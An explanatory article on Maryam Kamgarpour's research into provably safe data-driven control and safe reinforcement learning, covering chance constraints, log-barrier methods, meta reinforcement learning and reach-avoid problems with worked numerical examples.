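# Maryam Kamgarpour on safety for autonomous systems that learn

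## The grant description: safety as constraints that must be proved to hold

Maryam Kamgarpour is a control theorist at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland, where she heads SYCAMORE, the Systems Control and Multiagent Optimization Research lab. Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system, such as an aircraft or a power grid, by choosing its inputs from moment to moment. Much of her work concerns systems that have to learn part of what they need from data. Safety in this work means that the algorithm comes with a theorem that the system will respect specified limits, on average or with a stated probability.

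According to Luterbacher (2024), in *Maryam Kamgarpour wins European Control Award*, Kamgarpour comes from Iran and moved to Canada at 15. She studied at the University of Waterloo and took her doctorate in engineering at the University of California, Berkeley. She then held faculty posts at ETH Zürich and the University of British Columbia before joining EPFL in autumn 2021. In 2024 she won the European Control Award, which the European Control Association gives to young researchers. Her current EPFL staff biography, *Maryam Kamgarpour*, lists her as an associate professor.

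### A car keeping its distance

A car following another along a motorway illustrates most of the vocabulary. The following car's *state* is its position and speed. Its *action*, several times a second, is to accelerate or brake. The *dynamics* are the law by which the state changes after an action. The new position is the old one plus speed times elapsed time, and the new speed depends on the pedals, the slope, the tyres and chance. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of several actions, in each situation, such as "brake harder the further the gap falls below 40 metres". A *constraint* is a condition to respect, such as that the gap never drops below 2 metres. The states that meet it make up the *safe set*, and a policy that satisfies the constraints is *feasible*.

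A system that is inside the safe set now may be unable to stay there. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 7 metres behind a stationary lorry, still meets the 2-metre rule, but braking cannot prevent a violation because the car needs 25 metres to stop at a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared. A proof of safety therefore has to show that the constraint holds along the whole path ahead as well as at the present moment.

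Two quite different things can be uncertain here. One is the dynamics, for example how the brakes bite on a wet road. The other is the safe set itself, whose edge is the rear bumper of the car in front and moves as that driver pleases. (The border between them is partly a modelling choice. Put the other car's position into the state, and its driver's habits become dynamics.)

### What the project proposes

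Kamgarpour states the problem most fully in a first-person grant description, *Learning for Safety in Data-driven Control*, on the Swiss AI Research Overview Platform. The entry lists her and Giulio Salizzoni and was last updated in February 2023. It gives no funder, start or end date, or publications, so it isn't enough to link particular papers to the project with much confidence.

Kamgarpour argues that transport networks, factories and drug dosing involve systems too large, or parameters too uncertain, for anyone to derive an accurate model from first principles. Sensors, meanwhile, supply data faster than ever before, so control has moved from physics towards data. But until someone has proved a data-driven method safe, she writes, engineers "cannot employ" it where a failure could do serious harm. Her examples are autonomous driving, robots working with humans and personalised medicine.

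That "cannot" is too strong as a description of practice, since industries do put systems into service on the basis of testing. It reads better as a norm about what should count as sufficient evidence. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) share the worry but answer it differently. In *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, they grant that data-driven methods often give only limited formal guarantees, and argue for provable mechanisms at run time. A safety filter is a separate component that checks each proposed action and overrides dangerous ones, so the proof can be about the filter instead of the learned controller. But the filter still needs a description of the safe set to check against, and Kamgarpour thinks researchers have taken that description for granted.

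She defines the problem as controlling a dynamical system under constraints on its states and inputs when the model or the constraints are initially uncertain. She writes that past work has mainly assumed unknown dynamics and known constraints. The opposite case is common. In traffic, the safe set depends on where nearby vehicles will go. A robot in an unexplored building starts without a map of the walls. In medicine, the tolerable doses depend on how a patient responds, which the doctor learns only by treating them. Her reading of the literature has some independent support from the period. According to *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021), it was "not yet well established how to infer constraints from data".

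The project has four aims. The first is to study sample complexity, meaning how much data a controller needs before anyone can guarantee anything about it. The second is to find a way to model the probability distributions behind an estimated safe set. The third is to design controllers that satisfy "suitably defined notions of risk and safety", and the fourth is to test the algorithms in realistic simulations and on an experimental platform in the lab. The description commits her to proving that constraints hold, but it doesn't specify in what sense they must hold.

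### Pricing an uncertain obstacle in metres

The most common choice is a *chance constraint*, which requires a condition to hold with at least a given probability *p*. Suppose the car measures its gap to an obstacle with an error that follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the designers accept a 5% risk, so *p* is 95%. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so the car must plan to stay 1.645 × 0.5, or about 0.82 metres, further away than it would if the measurement were perfect. Adding this margin turns the chance constraint into an ordinary constraint, which an optimiser can handle.

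Under the Gaussian assumption, reducing the allowed risk from 1% to one in a million increases the margin only from 1.16 metres to 2.4 metres. The increase is this small only if extreme errors are as rare as they would be under a Gaussian distribution, which is the hardest part of the assumption to check from data.

The calculation also assumes that the mean and spread of the error are known, but in practice they have to be estimated. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour (2021), in *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees*, address this problem for a vehicle with known dynamics and obstacles whose positions are Gaussian, when the planner has only samples of those positions from sensors or past records. The paper credits a Swiss National Science Foundation grant and a Canadian grant but doesn't name the project above, so it is best read as an example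 of the same problem, not as a result of that project's grant.

They first warn against treating the sample average as the true mean and adding the usual margin. The average is as likely to err in one direction as in the other, so half the time the resulting plan carries more than the permitted risk. More samples reduce the excess risk but not how often it occurs. With the numbers above, an estimate that is off by one standard error in the unsafe direction gives a true risk of about 9% with ten samples and 5.3% with a thousand.

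The cure is a larger margin, and its size follows from how far the estimates could plausibly be wrong. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour bound the two errors separately. For the mean, the bound is a multiple of the sample standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of samples. For the spread, they inflate the estimated variance by a factor taken from the chi-squared distribution, which describes how sample variances scatter around the true one. If *s* is the sample standard deviation, the margin in the one-dimensional example becomes

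1.645 × *s* × √(1 + *r*₂) + *r*₁,

where *r*₁ covers the error in the mean and *r*₂ the error in the variance. A second probability enters at this point. The samples may be so unrepresentative that a bound fails, and *δ* is the allowed probability of that. Letting each of the two bounds fail 5% of the time keeps *δ* to at most 10%. If the sample standard deviation comes out at 0.5 metres every time, the formula gives these margins:

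| Samples | Margin for a 5% risk |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.86 m |
| 100 | 1.05 m |
| 1,000 | 0.89 m |
| True mean and spread known | 0.82 m |

With ten samples, most of the extra distance, about 0.68 metres, is needed because the spread is unknown. Uncertainty about the mean adds only 0.36 metres. Ten observations can easily miss the large errors and make a noisy sensor look accurate.

The car must stay safe through all such moments in a drive. The joint probability of this is usually too hard to compute exactly, so Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour use Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. The planner can then divide a total risk budget among the events. Over 25 time steps with one obstacle, a 5% budget leaves 0.2% per step, and the margin grows from 0.82 metres to 1.44 even when the true distribution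 is known. It would grow to 1.65 metres if the planner also divided each step's share among the four sides of a rectangular obstacle. They prove that this further division is unnecessary, because a car misses the obstacle if it is on the right side of just one face, so the other faces need no share of the budget. The planner can divide *δ* in the same way. To keep *δ* to one in a thousand over ten steps and five obstacles, it needs bounds that each fail at most once in 100,000. This widens the bounds less than it might seem, because their width grows roughly with the logarithm of that number.

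In their first simulation, a robot has to go around two walls of uncertain position to reach a target, with a 5% risk allowed over ten seconds. They compared three planners. The first used the true mean and spread, and the second used 1,259 samples and the enlarged margins. The third used the scenario approach, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution and requires the path to clear every sampled position of the walls. They repeated the planning 100 times and tested each plan on 100,000 fresh draws of the walls. The plans broke the constraint about 4.8% of the time with the true distribution, between 1% and 2% with the enlarged margins, and 1% or less with the scenario approach. The safer planners did worse on the planning objective, and the scenario approach took the widest detour. The scenario approach also had to solve a problem with 25,292 constraints, compared with 132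 for the enlarged margins, because each sample adds its own constraints, while the enlarged-margin method uses the samples only to compute a mean and a spread.

So the guarantee held with more margin than necessary. The extra margin is a drawback, because with few samples the margins can grow until no path is left. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) addresses a closely related problem, how to build a set of decisions that lies inside an unknown feasible set with high probability. An empty set meets this requirement trivially, so the difficulty is making the set large enough to be useful.

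The second simulation is closer to the motorway example. A car travelling at 19.44 metres per second (70 km/h) in the fast lane meets another merging in front of it. Every 0.2 seconds the controller measures the other car's position, updates its estimate, plans the next five seconds and carries out only the first step of the plan. The simulation penalises hard braking, swerving and departures from the lane centre and the target speed. Replanning reduced the total penalty from 3,785 for the initial plan to 1,766. The initial plan included a sharp reaction because the other car's future movement was so uncertain, and regular measurements then stopped that uncertainty from growing.

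The theorem for this replanning scheme assumes that a plan satisfying the enlarged margins exists at every step. When no such plan exists, the theorem does not apply, and a real car would need a separate fallback. The Gaussian assumption is also doubtful for drivers, because the distribution for a driver who may either merge or hold back has two peaks with little between them. The lab took up this problem soon afterwards, and EPFL's list of its publications includes two papers from 2022 on planning against "multimodal" uncertainty, meaning distributions with several peaks. The samples used in this work come from sensors and old recordings, so collecting them endangers nobody. A controller that can learn only by acting raises the further problem of safe exploration, where every policy it tries while learning must also be feasible.

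### How she presents the work

Kamgarpour's talks add little to the definition of safety. In the abstract of EPFL's *Autonomy under Uncertainty* (2021), a seminar she gave while still at British Columbia, she describes "control design for ensuring system safety" and emphasizes algorithms with provable guarantees when uncertainty grows and data are plentiful. The title of her inaugural lecture, EPFL's *Towards learning for safety and coordination in uncertain dynamical systems* (2022), also pairs safety with uncertainty. Her abstract for EPFL's *MechE Seminar* (2025) refers to "learning safe controllers", and the uncertainty comes from complicated models and interacting subsystems. Neither abstract defines "safe", which in the grant description and the papers means that constraints hold.

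The biographies have changed more visibly. An older one at EPFL puts "safe decision-making and control under uncertainty" first among her subjects. In the current one the word "safe" is gone from the account of her research. The subject is now "control and learning in stochastic and multi-agent systems", along with mechanism design, which was there before, and inverse control and learning, which was not. (Inverse methods work backwards from observed behaviour to the objective behind it.)

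Her newest project is still about safety. The European Research Council's *ERC Consolidator Grants 2025 List of Principal Investigators* (2025) gives its title as "Control for Safety-Constrained Interactive Systems", or CONCISE, and her biography dates the grant from 2026 to 2031. The summary in EPFL's *Three STI Professors win ERC Consolidator Grants* (2025) makes almost the same complaint as the earlier description, that artificial intelligence has produced algorithms that scale to large decision problems but lack provable guarantees when they run real systems. CONCISE has a broader setting, dynamic games, in which several decision-makers act over time and each one's choices affect the others. In the 2021 simulation, the merging car kept to its manoeuvre whatever the car behind it did. In a game it would respond, and the safe set of each car would then depend partly on the other's policy.

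## Safe reinforcement learning: keeping to the constraints while learning

A reinforcement learner often lacks even a model of its own dynamics, which the motorway planner had. It runs a policy, records the rewards and shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher rewards. Its data come from its own behaviour, so a dangerous policy can cause harm before the learner detects the danger.

### Feasible on average, at the end, or throughout

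Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, use the standard model for such problems, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In each state *s* the policy picks an action *a*, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on *s* and *a*. The learner then receives a reward *r*₀ and one further number *r*ᵢ for each constraint *i*. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later amounts count for less. The expected totals for a policy π are

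*V*ᵢ(π) = E[*r*ᵢ(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ *r*ᵢ(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ² *r*ᵢ(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …],

and the task is to maximise *V*₀ while keeping *V*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every constraint.

For the car, the constraint signal could be 0.01 at each moment when the gap is at least 2 metres and −0.99 when it is smaller. Then *V*₁ ≥ 0 means that the car spends, in expectation, at most 1% of its discounted time too close, so the CMDP constraint limits violations without ruling them out.

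In a CMDP, safe exploration requires *V*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every constraint and every policy tried. Most of the earlier algorithms that Ni and Kamgarpour compare have weaker guarantees. Several bound only the average violation during learning. If a constraint value is −0.3 for the first 500 policies and +0.3 for the next 500, the average is zero, so the algorithm satisfies the bound even though half the policies violated the constraint. Another algorithm, RPG-PD, guarantees feasibility only for the last policy.

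Many of these algorithms are primal-dual methods, which penalize violations of each constraint and raise the penalty while violations continue. They find the right penalty partly by violating the constraint, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a road.

### How the log barrier works

Kamgarpour first worked on the alternative with Ilnura Usmanova and Andreas Krause at ETH Zürich. They studied black-box optimisation, where one can measure a function at chosen points but has no formula for it. *Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) presents a method that starts from a known safe point and improves on it using noisy measurements, with a proof that the search stays within the constraints with high probability. A companion paper, *Log Barriers for Safe Non-convex Black-box Optimization* (2019), builds on Hinder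 and Ye's rule for choosing step lengths. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) introduces a less conservative step rule, in an algorithm called LB-SGD (log-barrier stochastic gradient descent). Ni and Kamgarpour apply this algorithm to CMDPs.

Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. LB-SGD replaces the constrained problem with an unconstrained one, which is to maximise

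*B*(θ) = *V*₀(θ) + η Σᵢ log *V*ᵢ(θ).

The second term is the log barrier. As any constraint value falls towards zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so no gain in reward can make up for touching the boundary. The weight η sets how far from the boundary the barrier has a noticeable effect.

For example, if the problem is to maximise *x* subject to *x* ≤ 1, and η = 0.1, the surrogate is *x* + 0.1 log(1 − *x*) and its gradient is 1 − 0.1/(1 − *x*). At *x* = 0.5 the gradient is +0.8, so the search moves towards the boundary. At *x* = 0.95 it is −1, so the search moves back. The gradient is zero at the new optimum, *x* = 0.9, which is 0.1 below the true maximum. Reducing η to 0.01 would shrink this gap to 0.01, but the search would then settle ten times closer to the boundary.

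In reinforcement learning, the learner has to estimate the whole gradient, ∇*V*₀ + η Σᵢ ∇*V*ᵢ/*V*ᵢ. It estimates each *V*ᵢ by running the current policy many times and averaging the discounted totals. It estimates the gradients ∇*V*ᵢ with a standard formula that makes actions more likely when high totals followed them.

Dividing by *V*ᵢ magnifies estimation errors near the boundary. In the example, suppose the learner misjudges the margin 1 − *x* by up to 0.02. When the true margin is 0.5, the estimated gradient stays between 0.79 and 0.81. When the true margin is 0.05, it can range from −2.33 to −0.43. In Ni and Kamgarpour's bound, the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows with the inverse fourth power of the margin, so halving the margin takes 16 times as many runs.

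A long step can also jump over the barrier. From *x* = 0.5, adding the whole gradient of 0.8 would land at 1.3. LB-SGD therefore computes a new step length each time, using a pessimistic estimate of the remaining margin, a high estimate of how fast the step would use it up, and a bound on how sharply the constraint can curve. The step uses at most half the margin. A second cap keeps it short enough that the barrier's gradient does not change too much. With exact measurements, these rules take *x* from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.797, 0.823 and 0.840, in ever shorter steps towards 0.9.

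The proof of safety is then short, because the next policy is feasible whenever the current policy is feasible and the estimates are within their error bounds. As with the motorway planner, Boole's inequality lets the designer divide δ among the separate estimates.

The argument holds only if the first policy is already strictly feasible, and the algorithm cannot find such a policy itself. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always clear how to design one in advance.

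### The guarantee and its price

Under their assumptions, Ni and Kamgarpour prove that with high probability every policy in the sequence satisfies the constraints and the final one comes within about ε of the best achievable reward, apart from an error that depends on how rich the class of policies is. This reward guarantee is stronger than the earlier one for LB-SGD. For general non-convex problems, LB-SGD is guaranteed only to reach a stationary point, where small changes no longer help but a quite different policy might still be better.

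The number of samples is on the order of ε⁻⁶, the product of roughly ε⁻² updates and ε⁻⁴ runs per update. The bound includes that many runs per update because it has to allow for policies within a distance of order ε from the boundary, where estimates require more samples. Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with C-NPG-PDA, an algorithm by Bai and colleagues that needs about ε⁻⁴ samples but guarantees zero violation only on average over learning. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the difference is a factor of 100 at ε = 0.1 and 10,000 at ε = 0.01.

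The constants are enormous, though. The full bound includes the factor (1 − γ)^−(10+12*m*), where *m* is the number of constraints. With γ = 0.9 and one constraint, that factor alone is 10²². The bound is for the worst case, and the experiments needed far less data, but an engineer couldn't use it to plan the number of runs. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether the extra data requirement comes from safe exploration itself or from their algorithm and its analysis.

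Besides the safe starting policy, the theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The probabilities of actions change smoothly with the parameters.
- Near the boundary there is always some direction that moves away from all the nearby constraints at once. (The technical name is the extended Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification.) A narrow corridor between two opposing constraints breaks this condition. Without it, the policies can drift to a distance of order e^(−1/η) from the boundary, or about 0.00005 for η = 0.1, and the learner would need an extreme number of runs to estimate anything there.
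- The policies stay random enough to keep exploring, a condition called relaxed Fisher non-degeneracy. Ni and Kamgarpour show that the common softmax policies, which turn scores into probabilities, lose this property as they become deterministic, so the designer has to keep the parameters within bounds.
- The class of policies is rich enough to come close to the best one, which the paper expresses as a bounded transfer error.

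The condition about corridors is probably the hardest to check in advance. Ni and Kamgarpour note that it is generally infeasible to calculate the distance at which the condition starts to hold. They add that the algorithm can run without knowing this distance, because a barrier weight larger than the theory allows still keeps the policies away from the boundary.

### What the experiments found

Usmanova and colleagues first compared LB-SGD with two methods based on Bayesian optimisation, which build a statistical model of the unknown functions. On a test problem with four variables, LB-SGD took 0.8 seconds on average, LineBO took 41 seconds and a faster variant of SafeOpt took 213 seconds. On another with 20 variables, LB-SGD took 2.7 seconds and LineBO took 1,038. LB-SGD may stop at a local optimum where SafeOpt would find the global one, but policies often have far more than 20 parameters,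 and SafeOpt is not practical at that scale.

Their larger test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal area without hitting obstacles, using only its own camera to see. The policy had about 588,400 parameters and came from LAMBDA, a system that learns a model of its environment from images. To get a safe starting policy, they first trained the robot on an easier version with a larger goal area. They then switched to the smaller goal and continued training with either LB-SGD or the augmented Lagrangian, a method that has to learn how heavily to penalize violations. They tested three kinds of robot with five random seeds each. After the switch, the constraint values quickly rose past the limit with the augmented Lagrangian. LB-SGD kept the robots within the limit, but they ended up performing slightly worse.

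This is evidence that the method can work at scale, but the theorem does not cover this case. As the paper states, LAMBDA estimates rewards and constraints from its own learned model, which biases them in ways the theory does not allow for.

Ni and Kamgarpour ran a much smaller test, on a six-by-six grid. The agent moves in the chosen direction 90% of the time and in a random other direction otherwise. It earns 1 per step once it reaches the goal and incurs a penalty of 10 for entering either of two forbidden strips. They compared LB-SGD with RPG-PD and with IPO, which also uses a log barrier but keeps a fixed step size, and ran each algorithm ten times.

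All three kept to the constraints, but IPO and RPG-PD did so only after their step sizes were tuned by hand. After 4,000 updates, LB-SGD was about 0.02 from the boundary, where the best policy lies, and RPG-PD was about 0.5 from it. LB-SGD had used more data by then, with 3,000 runs per update compared with 800 for RPG-PD. A well-tuned IPO learned faster than LB-SGD and came closer to the optimal reward. That advantage matters less on a real system, where tuning by trial and error means trying step sizes that may be unsafe.

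Ni and Kamgarpour also report that any of the algorithms, including LB-SGD, may occasionally produce an infeasible policy because of estimation errors. They responded by returning to earlier policies, collecting more runs and taking a smaller step. Occasional infeasible policies are compatible with a guarantee that holds with high probability, but the recovery starts only after one has appeared. The method also uses many runs. At 3,000 runs per update, 4,000 updates take 12 million runs, a large number for a grid of 36 cells.

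### Taking the risks in simulation

Few real systems can be run millions of times. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) move most of the learning into a simulator, where constraint violations hurt nobody. They use meta reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. The real task is unknown but comes from the same distribution as the practice tasks, and the agent needs to explore safely only on the real task.

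In the simulator, the algorithm collects a set of tasks large enough that a new one will almost certainly resemble one of them. It learns a near-optimal policy for each task, and a single cautious policy that is feasible for all of them. The central assumption is that such a cautious policy exists, with a margin ξ to spare on every task. Ni and Kamgarpour give the example of a driving policy that avoids all collisions in every task.

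On the real task, the algorithm begins with the cautious policy. It then picks the candidate with the highest predicted reward and uses it for a small share of the runs. If the observed totals differ too much from the prediction, it discards the candidate and tries the next one. If they agree, it raises the candidate's share in stages until it uses the candidate for almost every run.

The number of real samples needed is on the order of

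*C* / (ξ² ε² (1 − γ)⁵),

ignoring logarithms, where *C* counts how many tasks it takes to represent the distribution. Ni and Kamgarpour also prove a matching lower bound. For some distributions of tasks, no algorithm can reliably find a feasible, near-optimal policy with fewer samples, apart from logarithmic factors. This settles for the new setting a question that the 2025 paper left open for the old one. A smaller margin ξ makes the problem harder in both bounds.

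The improvement from ε⁻⁶ to ε⁻² is somewhat smaller than it looks, because *C* also grows as ε shrinks. If the tasks differ in one number that follows a Gaussian distribution, *C* grows like 1/ε, which makes the total about ε⁻³. If they differ in *d* ways and are spread evenly, *C* grows like ε⁻ᵈ, and Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that practice in the simulator then helps little.

They tested the algorithm on a seven-by-seven grid where tasks differ only in how often the agent fails to move as intended. The best route is a shortcut between two danger zones when these errors are rare, but a detour along the edge when they are more frequent. The new algorithm and three others, including LB-SGD, all stayed safe on ten test tasks. The new one had about 50% less regret than the best of the others, where regret is the total reward lost compared with using the best policy from the start.

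This test suits the method well. Only the noise level varies, and a policy that is feasible at the highest level is feasible at all the lower ones, so the cautious policy was easy to find. The guarantee does not cover the harder problem of a real task unlike anything in the simulator, which Ni and Kamgarpour name as future work.

### Safe in expectation and safe on each run

The 2026 algorithm mixes two policies by drawing one at random at the start of a run and following it to the end. The mixture's constraint value is therefore the weighted average of the two policies' constraint values, and the mixture is feasible if that average is at least zero.

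For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that the cautious policy satisfies the constraint with a margin of 0.2 and a second policy violates it by 0.3. If the second policy runs 40% of the time, the average margin is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0, so the mixture counts as feasible. If each run were the treatment of one patient, four patients in ten would get a policy that violates the constraint on its own.

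The algorithm is much more conservative than the definition requires. With a margin of 0.2 and γ = 0.9, its formula gives a new candidate about 1% of the runs at first (ignoring small corrections for estimation error), few enough for the average to stay positive even if the candidate violates the constraint at every step. By the time a candidate is used for nearly all runs, it has to be nearly feasible itself. But early on, some real runs may still follow a policy that violates the constraint.

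The same issue arises with a single policy. In the 2025 gridworld, entering a forbidden strip has a cost of 10, and the expected discounted total for each strip may not exceed 2. With γ = 0.7, the cost of entering three steps into a run is discounted to 3.43. A policy could therefore enter the strip once, at that step, in 58% of its runs and still satisfy the constraint.

A chance constraint on whole runs is stricter in this respect. With *p* at 95%, at most one run in twenty could contain any violation, however late. But a chance constraint treats a brief violation and a catastrophic one alike, while an expected total accounts for size and duration. The better notion of safety depends on the harm. An expected total suits machine wear or energy use, where savings in one run can offset excess in another, but it is unsuitable for collisions.

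Wendl, As and colleagues come closer to protecting individual runs in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026). Their algorithm, SOOPER, also assumes a cautious policy, but it can switch to that policy in the middle of a run. It adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost to come, and switches when the sum reaches the budget. They tested it in simulation and on physical hardware. They also criticise optimisation methods like LB-SGD for often neglecting exploration, the active search for informative data. However, SOOPER's theorem limits only the expected cost of an episode, so an unlucky run can go over the budget even after the switch.

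## Reach-avoid problems: arriving at a goal without entering danger

A delivery drone can satisfy a collision constraint by never taking off, so a reach-avoid specification also requires it to reach its goal. The designer names a safe set, a target set inside it and a time limit of *H* steps. A run meets the specification if it enters the target set by step *H* and stays in the safe set at every step until then. Ni and Kamgarpour (2024), in *A learning-based approach to stochastic optimal control under reach-avoid constraint*, motivate this by the need to avoid events like collisions while finishing tasks like delivering cargo.

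A drone that hovers safely until time runs out has therefore failed, just like one that crashes. The requirement also ends on arrival, so a drone that lands on its target at step 10 and rolls into a crowd at step 11 has still met it. A designer who wants the drone to stay safe after landing has to add another requirement.

### Planning with a known model

Kamgarpour has worked on reach-avoid problems since at least 2011, when she published a paper with Sean Summers, John Lygeros and Claire Tomlin on problems with random obstacles. In *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes* (2014; journal version 2017), Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues look for the policy most likely to meet the reach-avoid specification when the dynamics are known. They argue that many tasks are easier to state as sets to reach and avoid than as a sum of costs.

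The standard method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the deadline. Each state has a value, which is the best achievable probability of success from there. The value is 1 in the target set and 0 outside the safe set. Everywhere else it is the expected value of the next state under the best available action. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a robot next to its target can make a bold move, which arrives 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, or a cautious one, which arrives half the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. With one step left, the bold move is better, and the value is 0.9. With two steps left, the cautious move is better, because it gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. So the best action depends on the time remaining as well as the state.

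The usual approach for continuous states is to lay a grid over the states and actions, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Fifty points in each of four state dimensions and two action dimensions make more than 15 billion combinations. Kariotoglou and colleagues replace the grid with linear programming, which optimises a linear objective under linear inequalities. In the example, the value with two steps left is the smallest number that is at least 0.9 and at least 0.95. Similarly, the true value function is the smallest function that satisfies one such inequality for every state and action.

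That program has infinitely many unknowns and inequalities. To make it finite, they write the value function as a weighted sum of a limited number of bell-shaped functions and enforce the inequalities only at randomly sampled states and actions.

The method still needs the full probability distribution of the next state, and it is most efficient when that distribution is a mixture of Gaussians. A weighted sum that satisfies all the inequalities is an upper bound on the best achievable probability, so the approximation can overestimate that probability. The bound can show that a task is too risky to attempt, but not that a particular policy is safe enough. Sampling the inequalities weakens even the upper bound.

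The objective includes only the probability of success. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) points out that maximising this probability can make a controller conservative. A drone might take a detour of several kilometres for a tiny gain in safety.

### Why the best policy may need memory

Ni and Kamgarpour drop the known model and turn the probability into a constraint. The task is to maximise the expected total reward over *H* steps, subject to

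P(the run meets the specification) ≥ *p*.

This is a chance constraint on the whole run. The reward can measure anything else, such as speed. Under this constraint, a policy that depends only on the current state and time may be suboptimal, because two runs can be in the same state at the same time even though one has already failed and the other can still succeed.

Ni and Kamgarpour demonstrate this in an example with six states, *s*₀ to *s*₅, and three steps. From *s*₀ the system moves to *s*₁ or *s*₂ with equal probability, then to *s*₃. The policy's choice of action matters only at *s*₃, where *a*₀ leads to the target, *s*₄, and *a*₁ leads to *s*₅, which gives the only reward, 1. The safe set contains every state except *s*₂ and *s*₅. The required probability *p* is 0.4.

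Half the runs pass through *s*₂ and fail there, whatever the policy does. The other half pass through *s*₁, arrive at *s*₃ still safe, and succeed only if the policy picks *a*₀. To succeed in 40% of all runs, the policy must therefore pick *a*₀ in at least 80% of the runs through *s*₁.

A policy with memory can pick *a*₀ exactly that often after *s*₁ and always pick *a*₁ after *s*₂. A memoryless policy's choice can't depend on the route taken, so it has to pick *a*₀ 80% of the time after both.

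| Route to *s*₃ | Share of runs | Probability of *a*₁ with memory | Probability of *a*₁ without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through *s*₁, still safe | 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Through *s*₂, already failed | 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Expected reward | | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The expected reward is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 with memory and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2 without it. Ni and Kamgarpour give 0.1 for the memoryless policy, which is the contribution of only one route and looks like a slip. Their conclusion still holds, since 0.6 is larger than either figure.

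### A flag with three values

Remembering the whole history would make the problem unmanageable, but the policy needs only one fact from it. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, add a flag to the state, with the value 0 for a run that has failed, 1 for one that is still safe but has not arrived, and 2 for one that has arrived. After each step the flag changes as follows:

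- A flag of 0 or 2 never changes again.
- A flag of 1 becomes 2 if the new state is in the target set, stays 1 if the new state is elsewhere in the safe set, and becomes 0 if the new state is unsafe.

A run meets the specification exactly when its flag is 2 at the end. The probability of success is therefore the expected value of a signal that is 1 at the last step if the flag is 2, and 0 otherwise. This makes the problem a CMDP with at most three times as many states. In the example, *s*₃ splits into two states, one with flag 1 and one with flag 0, and a policy that depends only on the current state and flag achieves the full 0.6.

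Schmid and colleagues solve the larger problem with a sequence of linear programs, which requires knowing the system's dynamics. Ni and Kamgarpour use the same flag but learn the policy from runs of the real system.

### Learning without a model

The learning algorithm again uses the log barrier, this time to maximize the expected reward plus η log(*V* − *p*), where *V* is the probability that the current policy meets the specification. It estimates *V* as the share of runs that end with the flag at 2. The earlier CMDP theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes discounted totals over unlimited time. A deadline requires a policy that changes with the time remaining, so the new algorithm learns separate parameters for each step.

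Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy tried during learning meets the specification with probability above *p*. If *p* is 95%, each of these policies may still fail in up to one run in twenty. The guarantee on the final reward is the same as in the earlier theorem, and the number of runs is again on the order of ε⁻⁶.

Most of the assumptions carry over too, including that policies are smooth and keep exploring. Because there is only one constraint, the condition about narrow corridors becomes simpler. Whenever *V* is close to *p*, some small change in the parameters must raise *V* at a rate above a fixed minimum.

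The first policy must again be strictly feasible. Ni and Kamgarpour suggest checking that such a policy exists by computing the highest achievable probability with linear or dynamic programming. Both calculations need a model that the learner is assumed not to have, so in practice the first policy would have to come from a simulator or an existing controller.

A high *p* makes the estimates expensive. Suppose δ is 5%, spread over 1,000 updates, which leaves 0.005% for each. By the error bound in the paper, it takes about 13,000 runs to confirm that a policy is at least 0.02 above the required probability. If *p* is 99.9%, no policy can be more than 0.001 above it, and confirming half of that takes about 21 million runs before every update. (A bound that took account of how little the outcomes vary when failures are rare would need far fewer.)

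The paper has no experiments. Ni and Kamgarpour leave numerical simulations to future work, so the paper offers no evidence about how many runs the method needs in practice or how well it works when its assumptions hold only approximately.

### After a run has failed

In the six-state example, the policy with memory collects 0.4 more reward than the memoryless one, all of it from runs that have already failed. Once a run has passed through *s*₂, the optimal policy always goes to the unsafe state that gives a reward. It also sends a fifth of the runs that are still safe into that state. The best achievable probability of success is 0.5 and the constraint requires only 0.4, so the policy trades the difference for more reward.

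Both effects follow from the formula. One can rewrite the constrained problem as maximising the reward plus a bonus λ for every run that meets the specification, with λ just large enough to achieve the required probability. In the example λ is 1. While a run is still safe, *a*₀ earns the bonus of 1 and *a*₁ earns the reward of 1, so the two are equally good and the policy can mix them. Once a run has failed, it can no longer earn the bonus, so only the reward matters. The same happens in any problem of this form, since no action taken after a failure can change the probability of success.

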